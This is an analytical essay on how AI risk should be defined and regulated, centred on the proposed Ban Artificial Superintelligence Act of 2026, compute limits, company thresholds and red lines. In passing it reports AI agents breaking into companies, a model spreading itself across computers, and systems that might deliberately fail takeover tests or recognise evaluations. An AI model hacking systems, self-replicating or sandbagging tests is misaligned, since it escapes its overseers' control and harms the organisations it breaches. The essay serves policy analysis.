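Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a third objection, which they call the checkpoints argument, that a slow process gives people many chances to notice a problem and intervene. This is a good reason to think that gradual loss of control is less likely than a simple extrapolation suggests, but it is weaker if each step benefits somebody powerful or if people are also losing the ability to intervene. The second step in the argument for gradual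 loss of control is also a forecast. If AI replaced only some kinds of work, institutions would still depend on people, and the later steps in the argument would be much weaker.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations worsen one another and wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

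A toy calculation shows how a threshold can miss gradual harm. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100, and any shock larger than its remaining resilience destroys it. AI-related harms reduce its resilience by 5 points a year and repairs restore 3. The society could survive a shock of 50 at first, but after 26 years its resilience would be 48 and the same shock would destroy it. The annual loss of 2 points would never count as a catastrophe, and investigators might later blame only the shock.

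The conclusion holds only if repairs fall short of losses. If repairs restored 5 points a year, resilience would stay at 100. Sceptics can fairly say that societies have absorbed many slow harms, including pollution and organised crime, by writing laws and building institutions after the damage became visible. They can also object that almost any social problem could count as a step towards collapse, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Kasirzadeh's case relies on the harms interacting, and researchers could look for that. For example, evidence that places where AI fraud had reduced trust recovered more slowly from unrelated crises would support her case. No such measurement yet supports a legal threshold.

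### The case for a short list

The companies have a reasonable defence for leaving these harms out. OpenAI's 2025 policy tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if it is instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule exists for harms that a developer must anticipate before release. A company can monitor slower harms after release and correct them, as OpenAI did within days of the sycophantic update.

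None of the observed harms comes near OpenAI's standard, and none clearly meets the lower legal one of over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident:

| Case | Largest single event | Why no trigger applied |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides described in lawsuits | One or two deaths in each reported case | Ordinary conversational abilities |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Eight victims killed and about two dozen injured | No listed ability involved |
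| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | Two killed | No listed ability involved |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 organisations targeted, a few breached | No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy |
| Persuasion | No known incident | Dropped by OpenAI in 2025 |

Tumbler Ridge comes closest, with about 32 victims, but it would fall short even if every injury had been serious. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $4 million for a successful intrusion into a large company gives $120 million if all 30 attempted intrusions in the espionage campaign had succeeded. Reaching a billion dollars would take 250 such intrusions, although the estimate may not capture the value of stolen state or industrial secrets.

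Whether harm from chatbots passes the legal threshold depends on what counts as one incident. Each suicide is a separate event, but the April 2025 update was a single decision that reached every GPT-4o user of ChatGPT at almost the same time. The plaintiffs' petition implies that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring. If 0.15 percent of them, or 750,000 people, were showing signs of suicidal planning, the update would have passed the threshold by leading to death or serious injury for about one in 15,000 of those people. Nobody has shown that it did, and the 0.15 percent comes from a later model. But harm on that scale would count only if the definition grouped deaths and injuries by cause rather than by event.

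The second part of the defence is that ordinary law can deal with everything below the threshold. The plaintiffs are using product liability, negligence and wrongful death claims that long predate AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other US states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Iowa's suit adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents, so ordinary law may also apply to the Hugging Face incident.

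As a defendant, however, OpenAI argues that much of this law does not apply to it. It says that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability for defective products. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat. In the Florida State University cases, it has asked a court to dismiss the claims, arguing that established law does not recognise them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Defendants usually raise every argument they can, and the courts may reject these. If the courts accept them, ordinary law will cover much less than defenders of short lists assume.

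A duty to warn would also be hard to carry out well. Suppose 8,000 of 800 million users, or one in 100,000, are planning violence. A filter that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 7,200 people planning violence and about 800,000 who are not. OpenAI makes a similar point about its mental health figures, comparing them to tests for a rare disease. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say trained investigators had already reviewed the account and judged the threat credible. If that is true, the filter worked and the company failed in how it responded.

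Courts are also slow. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from December 2026, describes families who still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible more than a year after the Raine family sued. The law can compensate them and deter other companies, but before it does, an update may have reached hundreds of millions of people.

The last part of the defence is that companies can add to their lists. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies in its standard pre-release tests, and Google DeepMind added manipulation before any disaster forced it to. But companies also remove items, as OpenAI did with persuasion and Anthropic did with self-replication. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, five months after it caught the spies, and the policy still had no cyber threshold in April.

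### What a longer list would catch

Each new entry on a list also adds false alarms. In the invented example from the start, 5 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a test flags 4 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Suppose a regulator adds a second test that catches the fifth dangerous system but also flags about one in ten of the harmless systems that the first test did not flag. The ban now covers all 5 dangerous systems and about 190 harmless ones, and the share of banned systems that are dangerous falls from 3.8 to 2.6 percent.

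Blocking 90 useful systems to prevent one more catastrophe might be worthwhile, but the trade-off gets worse as more tests are added. If every test wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless systems and the errors are independent, three tests flag 27 percent of them and eight flag 57 percent. The real totals would probably be lower, because abilities tend to rise together and the same advanced models would fail several tests.

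Which ability a new entry tests for matters more than how many entries the list has. A test for persuasion, deception, or the ability to comfort a lonely person would probably flag most of the 1,000 systems. The test for comforting would remove the chatbots that help people along with the ones that harm them.

A cyber entry is easier to defend because models differ widely in that skill. But a threshold low enough to cover the tools that the spies used in 2025 would also cover the programming agents that software companies use every day. Sycophancy is the least suited to a list of capabilities. As with deception, nearly every model is capable of it, so a regulator would have to measure how often a model is sycophantic.

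## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI could drop self-replication from their thresholds because they wrote the thresholds themselves. A bill before the US Congress would put capability triggers into federal law and enforce them with prison sentences. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Superintelligence loosely means AI that surpasses people at mental work in general. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a theoretical stage beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning.

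### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill also bans systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* adds the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

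The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development, obtain approval before release, and give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Because these rules would apply from development onward, they would cover models that a company never intends to release, like the research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

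The maximum prison sentence for breaking the ban would be 20 years. The government could also revoke a company's charter and seize and destroy its technology. The sponsors call the company penalty the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently ends its business. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a court would have to infer from test results that a system is superintelligent, whereas an inspector can establish that a device is a nuclear weapon by examining it.

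With penalties this heavy, a false alarm has far more serious consequences than it does under a company policy, where it usually means extra safeguards. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, did include a milder remedy for some systems. Sanders and Casar would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and reserve destruction for superintelligence itself.

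### Support and prospects

The sponsors base their case largely on the summer's break-ins by AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and on a similar incident at Meta, where a test setup mistakenly gave a model internet access and it hacked another company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes Meta's pledge to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if safeguards fell short, along with a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023, and argues that none of the three had done anything meaningful to honour these pledges. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later counts against that claim, though the company applied its own standards and could have decided otherwise.

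Some employees of AI companies agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

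Sanders also cites public opinion. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a report on his October essay in The Atlantic, gives his figures: 91 percent of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74 percent distrust the heads of AI companies and 73 percent fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Those answers show wide support for doing something about AI, but the people who gave them might still disagree about which systems to ban.

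The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced it. President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Senator John Kennedy, the only Republican at a recent closed briefing on AI, told reporters that he expected no AI legislation before 2027. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won both chambers in the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. However, the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

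Some advocates of AI regulation also had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agreed that Congress should act quickly to prevent irreversible harm but thought the bill overlooked other ways to do so, including proposals for independent bodies that would verify companies' safety practices.

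### From "match" to "exceed"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That description was close to the sponsors' definition of superintelligence at the time. As first summarized, the bill would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which would have included GPT-6 Astra if Brockman was right.

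The definition had changed by the time the sponsors introduced the bill. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of their release of 23 September, gives the later wording:

| Part of the definition | Early September summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
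| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Modification | Includes systems that people could easily modify to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Threat to humanity | Able to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

Together, the first two changes exclude many systems from the ban. Suppose that a regulator recognises 100 domains of mental work, and that a system is better than people in 30 and equal to them in 40. It matches or exceeds people in 70 domains, surely a broad range, so the early summary's wording would have covered it. It exceeds them in only 30, so the later wording would allow it. A modest improvement in 21 of the 40 domains where it was equal would raise that number to 51 and bring the system under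 the ban.

The result also depends on how the regulator counts. Suppose a system beats people in 25 of 40 listed domains, or 62.5 percent. If the regulator decides that those 25 overlap and merges them into 10 broader ones, the system beats people in 10 of 25 domains, or 40 percent, even though its abilities haven't changed. Counting tasks could give another answer, because some domains contain many more tasks than others. Stan's account of the bill refers to "domains or tasks", so a developer and a prosecutor could each choose the count that suited them.

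Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the system with. A system that outperforms 70 percent of adults at every kind of mental work is better than the average person but may be no better than specialists in any field. Інше ТВ describes superintelligence as a system smarter than any human, a much stricter standard than the one in the bill. A ban using that standard would allow even a system better than 99 percent of professionals in every field.

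GPT-6 Astra is hard to classify under the later wording. OpenAI rated it at its highest danger level for cyberattacks, and leading models already beat expert virologists on written questions and debate champions at persuasion. But Astra met only about 41 percent of the grading criteria when Reilly and colleagues asked AI agents to make real laboratory decisions. To interpret that score, a regulator would need to know how biologists do on the same decisions. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, which favours business-friendly rules, told reporters that some executives might say they had already passed the bill's threshold, and that this would make the bill a de facto ban on AI.

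A law of this kind would also change what executives say about their models. Brockman had a commercial reason to call Astra AGI, but if superintelligence carried a 20-year sentence, he would have a strong reason to describe the same model modestly. Regulators could not rely on developers' public claims and would need their own tests. Trump made the vocabulary more confusing that month by ordering the government to call all AI "super intelligence" in its documents.

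### Systems that someone could easily modify

The early summary's phrase about easy modification matters because, without a rule on modification, a developer could release a superintelligent system with a simple filter and argue that the released version falls short of the definition. This problem would be worst for models with published weights, because anyone can remove their safety training.

But people also modify AI systems by giving them more computing time, connecting them to tools, training them on new data or running many copies at once. If setting up a message board for 1,000 copies, like the one the Hugging Face attackers used, counts as an easy modification, testing the model alone will not show whether it is legal.

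Whether the ban covers a system then depends on the meaning of "easily". A change that costs $1,000 is easy for almost anyone, and one that costs $10 million is easy for a large company. A regulator could set a budget and a list of permitted changes, then have a skilled team try to push the system over the threshold within those limits. Developers could run the same test before release, but an outside team might later find a cheaper method, which could suddenly make a legal product illegal.

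### Testing for the power to disempower humanity

The second part of the definition is closer to the harm because it depends only on whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, not on how many kinds of mental work it does well. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, praised the sponsors for defining superintelligence partly by the capacity to overcome the federal government. According to TRT Haber, the group argues that this targets AI development that risks extinction without requiring anyone to work out in advance how such a system would operate.

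That flexibility makes the definition hard to apply. Nobody can run a full test, because a successful one would be the catastrophe. A regulator could simulate an attempt many times, but clean results would give limited reassurance. If a system fails in all of n independent simulations, the highest success rate compatible with the results, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly

p ≤ 3 / n

If a system fails in all 300 simulated takeover attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If a takeover killed everyone, a 1 percent chance would mean 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about 3 million simulations, all ending in failure. The figure would still apply only to the simulated world, and a system that recognised the test might fail on purpose.

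Supporters could point out that engineers certify nuclear reactors without causing a meltdown, by testing the parts and calculating how failures would spread. A department could similarly test whether a system can escape containment, earn money, break into defended networks, persuade officials and keep running after a shutdown order. But reactor engineers can use well-tested physics to predict how the parts behave together. Nobody has a tested theory that predicts when such abilities would together be enough to overpower governments, so experts could reasonably disagree about what the same scores mean.

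Whether the Act bans a system also depends on the world around it. As governments and companies connect more factories, weapons and power stations to AI, the same system would need less skill to seize control. A model could therefore be legal when its developer builds it and illegal a few years later without having changed. An illegal model could also become legal if governments improved their defences.

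It is also unclear how much human help a system could need and still qualify. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", so the sponsors were worried about both. But Stan describes a system that can plan and carry out the destruction itself. A model that could only help a group of officers stage a coup might not qualify, even though the coup would overthrow the government. The early summary's word "undermining" would have been easier to apply to such a model, and could also have covered any system persuasive enough to spread false claims about elections.

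A prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system had such power, which would be close to impossible before any attempt to use it, except perhaps with the developer's own records. Max called the penalties poorly defined and probably unconstitutional. One likely ground is that American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague to give people fair notice of what is forbidden. The threat of prison could still deter executives who were unsure whether their system qualified, but it would deter cautious companies more than reckless ones.

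Licensing handles this uncertainty better than prosecution. A department that must approve a system before release can refuse because the evidence is unclear, and the developer must then produce better evidence. The charter and approval rules could therefore provide most of the prevention, with the criminal ban as a backstop against companies that hide what they are building.

### The precursor abilities

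Casar assured the public that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". Whether that is true depends on how the department would interpret the precursors. Nearly every capable language model can deceive people, so a ban triggered by the ability to deceive would apply to ChatGPT and all its main rivals. Scripps News instead describes this part of the bill as a ban on models that try to deceive people or escape human oversight. That version concerns what models tend to do, so its reach would depend on the situations in which the department tested them.

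The weapons precursor can also be read broadly or narrowly. If the department banned any model that might help novices, it would prohibit the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, judging by the precautions both companies have taken since 2025. If it required proof of such help, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that it would have banned none of the models of mid-2025. The word "uplift" leaves both readings open until someone specifies the user, the comparison and the standard of proof.

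A system's ability to modify its own functions could mean rewriting its weights or editing the software around the model. Programming agents are built to change software, and one with access to its own files could change the program that runs it. Stan describes this ability as a warning sign, while Roll Call describes a ban on systems with precursors. Many harmless programming agents would trigger the warning, which would do little harm if the department then only looked more closely, but an automatic ban would do much more.

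### Counting operations

The pause depends on a simpler measure, training compute, which developers can estimate before a training run begins. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × n × D

where n is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. A model with 27 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the bill's limit. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads the same text needs about 1.8 × 10^25 and would have to wait.

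The limit is lower than in some other American proposals and laws. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and California's SB 53 both use 10^26. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25, but a developer can argue that its model does not. The presumption leads to duties such as testing and reporting instead of a halt.

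A developer with 10,000 processors, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in under 12 days. With 100,000 processors, it would take about 28 hours. The limit would therefore cover much of the large companies' ordinary work as well as their most ambitious projects.

Training compute predicts harm only indirectly. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and greater capability can make harm worse or more likely. A weak link at either step weakens the prediction. Suppose compute and general ability have a correlation of 0.8. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour under pressure. If compute affects behaviour only through ability, the correlation between compute and safe behaviour is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, and compute accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in safe behaviour. Supporters of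 the pause could fairly answer that they are worried about what systems can do, which compute predicts better.

The computing threshold covers harmless systems if developers use enough computing to train them. A company might train a large model to generate video or predict the weather, or train one inefficiently. The pause would also apply to a sufficiently large model for medical research, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

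Dangerous systems can also fall below the threshold. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread itself across computers in four countries in the Palisade experiment, has 27 billion parameters. By the formula, its developer would have had to train it on more than 60 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, not counting any later training. The Evo models that designed working viruses are relatively small too. The count also excludes the computing used to run a model after training.

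A fixed computing limit also becomes less informative over time, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the computing required falls to a third of its previous level each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 10^25 in 2.1 years, so the bill's lower limit would stay useful about two years longer than Hawley's. After three years, an ability that takes 10^25 today would take about 3.7 × 10^23, well within the reach of developers the pause was not meant to cover. Lawmakers could lower the limit regularly, but each reduction would cover more small companies.

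It also matters whether the count includes earlier training. Many small companies take a model with published weights and train it a little more. If the department counted the original training, a start-up that adapted a large published model to answer customers' questions would be developing advanced AI and would have to stop. If it counted only the new training, a developer could pass the limit in stages, keeping each run just below it. The ban on circumvention might deter this, but prosecutors would have to show that the developer had meant to evade the rule.

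### How long a pause would last

Supporters have a strong argument for using compute here despite these errors. A regulator can check the compute count before a dangerous system exists. Because the pause is temporary, wrongly judging a system dangerous delays it, but missing a dangerous one could cause irreversible harm. This argument is strongest for a short pause, because the losses from delaying useful systems grow every month.

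The pause would end when the department had staff and rules, neither of which is evidence about risk. An administration that wanted the pause to continue could hire slowly, and one that disliked it could quickly adopt weak rules. If Congress were to override Trump's opposition, his appointees would write the rules. Sanders and Casar would have a board of experts give the department scientific advice, but an advisory board cannot prevent either outcome.

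Casar acknowledged that critics, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Security experts said in June that Chinese models with published weights were only months behind the best American ones. If the gap were eight months and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a two-year American pause would delay a given ability by about eight months at most. After that, developers outside the pause would be ahead. The delay could be longer if those developers currently depend on following American work, but nobody knows by how much.

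Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international bans and use export controls in the meantime. Sanders also urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Eight months could be valuable if governments used them to reach an agreement. Without one, the pause would mainly change which country built the system, unless American systems were the most likely to go wrong.

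### AI that builds AI

Casar emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. An adviser who helped draft the bill told reporters that the precursor about AI research was meant to prevent this. Unlike the ability to help make weapons, the ability to do AI research isn't tied to a particular harm. It matters only if research speeds up, this leads to superintelligence, and people then lose control of it.

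Whether research would speed up without limit depends on two numbers. Suppose that each generation of AI makes research s times as fast as the previous generation did, and that each further improvement takes h times as much work as the last. If the first generation took T_0 months, the time needed for the generation n steps later is

T_n = T_0 × r^n, where r = h / s

With T_0 = 12, s = 1.25 and h = 1, r is 0.8, and each generation takes 20 percent less time than the last. Five generations would take about 40 months instead of 60, and in theory an endless series would finish within 60 months. If each improvement also takes 25 percent more work, r is 1 and generations keep arriving once a year. If it takes 50 percent more work, r is 1.2 and progress slows, even though each generation is better at research than the last.

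Supporters of the ban fear that r is already below 1 or soon will be. Sceptics expect improvements to become harder to find. They also point to physical limits, because experiments need processors and training runs take time however clever the researcher is. The ability to do AI research affects s but gives no direct information about h. A system could therefore meet the bill's precursor without setting off a runaway process, and nobody can tell in advance from its research skills alone whether it would set one off.

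It is also hard to say when a system "greatly" speeds up research. If AI does a share p of the work k times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, research as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

times as fast. If programming is 40 percent of the work and AI does it ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.56. To double the pace, AI working ten times faster would have to take over about 56 percent of the work. A company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all of its code while its research moved less than twice as fast.

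The bill's wording also covers systems that automate part of AI research without speeding it up, such as one that runs experiments overnight without supervision but produces results no sooner. Current programming agents do some of this work, and ordinary software companies use the same agents for other purposes. The same ability helps safety researchers, who write code and run experiments to find hidden faults in AI models. Banning the ability would remove these uses along with the dangerous one.

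Regulators could measure the pace of progress instead of testing skills and, for example, restrict a developer whose models improved twice as fast as before. That would be closer to what supporters fear. But a developer could double its pace without help from AI by buying twice as many processors, and AI could double the productivity of a laboratory with a shrinking budget without visibly changing its pace. The measurement would also need months of data, so the most dangerous period might begin before the rule applied.

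GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement, might already meet the precursor. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards at that rating, but under the bill the model could be banned if the department decided that High meant greatly speeding up research. Casar described the aim as stopping AI from developing new AI "instead of humans", which suggests a higher threshold where people no longer do the work. A company whose staff still chose the research questions could argue that it was below that threshold, however much of the research its AI did.

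## Prohibitions triggered by outcomes, uses or behaviour instead

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would base its prohibitions on what systems can do and how much computing went into training them. Lawmakers could instead act only after damage occurs, forbid particular uses, limit how systems behave or cap the estimated risk. Each approach already appears in a law or a detailed proposal, and each requires different observations at a different time.

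### Outcomes: 50 casualties or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the resulting damage. According to Anterola and colleagues, the laws cover risks that would materially contribute to harm above 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Both laws require developers to reduce the risk before that damage occurs. The definition sets how large a danger must be to count, and the developer must judge whether its model could cause one that large.

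Under a true outcome trigger, investigators would count the casualties or losses after a disaster, and a court would decide whether the AI system had materially contributed. This approach avoids banning harmless systems. Companies that expect to pay for damage also have a reason to prevent it, but that incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1,000 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion.

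Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI regulation, describes the extreme case of this problem in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, posted on the LessWrong forum in September 2025. She had seen proposals to ban AGI, defined as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She argues that a rule defined by its ultimate outcome cannot take effect until that outcome has happened, and that after extinction no one would be left to enforce it.

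Her argument defeats a ban triggered by extinction itself, but the proposals she criticises cover systems that *could* lead to extinction. A regulator can act on that possibility before anyone dies, just as SB 53 requires developers to act on catastrophic risk. The difficulty is proving the risk. Someone has to estimate how likely a particular system is to cause extinction, and the company's lawyers will reply that the evidence does not support the estimate. Sanders and Casar's definition has the same weakness where it covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity.

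### Uses: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans particular practices. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, lists several: subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, indiscriminately sorting people by their physical characteristics, social scoring, and some real-time identification of people by their faces or bodies.

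To enforce a ban on a particular use of AI, a regulator needs evidence of what a company or public authority is doing with a system, and can usually collect it only once the practice has begun. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of one of its advisory councils, explains that limits on use resemble other limits on human conduct, which typically rely on penalties after a violation.

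A ban on uses blocks few harmless systems. The software that identifies a protester in a crowd can also sort a family's photographs, and Article 5 can forbid the first use without restricting the second. Laws against hacking let a security firm use AI to look for flaws in its clients' software, because the clients have given permission.

However, a ban on particular uses works only if somebody can find the user and the user fears the penalty. Nobody can see what a person does at home with a downloaded model. Fines and prison do not deter a terrorist who expects to die. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, no person was using them for that purpose.

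Article 5 covers some harms that the companies' lists omit. Its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities comes closer than any company threshold to covering the harms alleged in the lawsuits about chatbots and suicide, although flattering a distressed user is not obviously exploitation. None of the Article 5 practices listed above would be likely to kill 50 people in one incident, so the list is of little use to a regulator concerned only with mass casualties.

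### Behaviour: limits on the system itself

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers offer examples under two headings:

| Limits on uses | Limits on behaviours |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on nuclear launches | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction |
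| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without authorisation |
| Posing as a human | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them |
| Sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children | |
| Manipulating large populations with better-than-expert persuasion | |

The headings do not match the triggers very well. Most of the limits on behaviours depend on what a system can do. The cyber example also depends on how the system is released, since it prohibits an "uncontrolled release". One of the abilities it covers is finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them, which depends on the defenders as well as the model.

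The persuasion example applies only if a system persuades better than human experts and somebody uses it to manipulate large populations. Unlike a threshold for persuasive ability alone, it would probably allow a health agency's vaccination campaign, though a hostile government could call that campaign manipulation.

The post on the OECD's website separates uses from behaviours more clearly. A ban on uses lets a system keep an ability but forbids people to apply it. A limit on behaviour applies to the system itself, which must never act in the forbidden way, even when a user orders it to. For example, a system would have to refuse every request for help with biological weapons and never claim to be human. The developer would have to prove before release that the system would comply.

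Proof requires a testable definition. The post suggests that policymakers start with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. Unauthorised self-copying suits this method because it involves identifiable actions. Seeking power is much harder to define. The post's suggested wording covers any action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that installs a useful program on its user's instructions might meet that definition, so its scope depends almost entirely on how "substantially" is interpreted.

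Even with a good definition, the post concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. The models also learn by imitating people, who do many of the forbidden things. And attackers search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a low average error rate offers little protection. If a model breaks a rule on one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts would find no violation 99 percent of the time, but an attacker needs to find only one such prompt and can then share it.

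Supporters of behavioural limits accept this consequence. They point out that a nuclear plant operator must prove that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. Applied strictly, this standard would block more AI systems than most capability triggers, because a developer would have to prove that even a weak chatbot would never pose as a human. The burden is reasonable for a ban on helping with biological weapons, where one failure could kill thousands, but much harder to justify for a ban on impersonating humans.

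The World Economic Forum group wants red lines to be clear, obviously justified and valid everywhere, and admits that several of its own candidates fall short. The usefulness of weapons advice depends on what the user already knows and intends, and the law on defamation and discrimination differs between countries. The group's proposed ban on breaking into computer systems meets all three criteria better, and it would have applied to what the agents did at Hugging Face, whatever their danger rating.

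It would have prevented the intrusion only if somebody had detected the tendency first, and tests of propensity are unreliable, partly because models recognise when they are being tested. The group therefore also recommends monitoring systems while they run and shutting them down automatically after a violation. That could have limited the damage at Hugging Face.

### Using a risk limit to place a capability threshold

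Regulators in some industries limit risk directly. Under US aviation rules, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether AI companies could do the same. A limit might state that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The researchers consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds, because they state directly how much danger people will accept. But nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably, and a company that has to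 stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend an indirect route:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies can start now, but regulators have the most legitimate claim to make this decision.
2. Model the ways in which an AI system could lead to the harm.
3. Identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
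4. Test for that capability, and rely mainly on the results when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

Training compute would serve only as an early filter to select models for closer scrutiny.

Under Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime model, a single limit on harm can translate into a different capability threshold for each release condition. Suppose a regulator caps the extra harm from attacks on large companies at $1 billion a year. At their rate of $3 billion for every 10 percentage points of success on the simulated network attack, the threshold is a success rate of about 3 percent for a model on public access and about 6 percent with ordinary safety filters. If only vetted users have access, it is about 37 percent, using the researchers' highest multiplier for that group.

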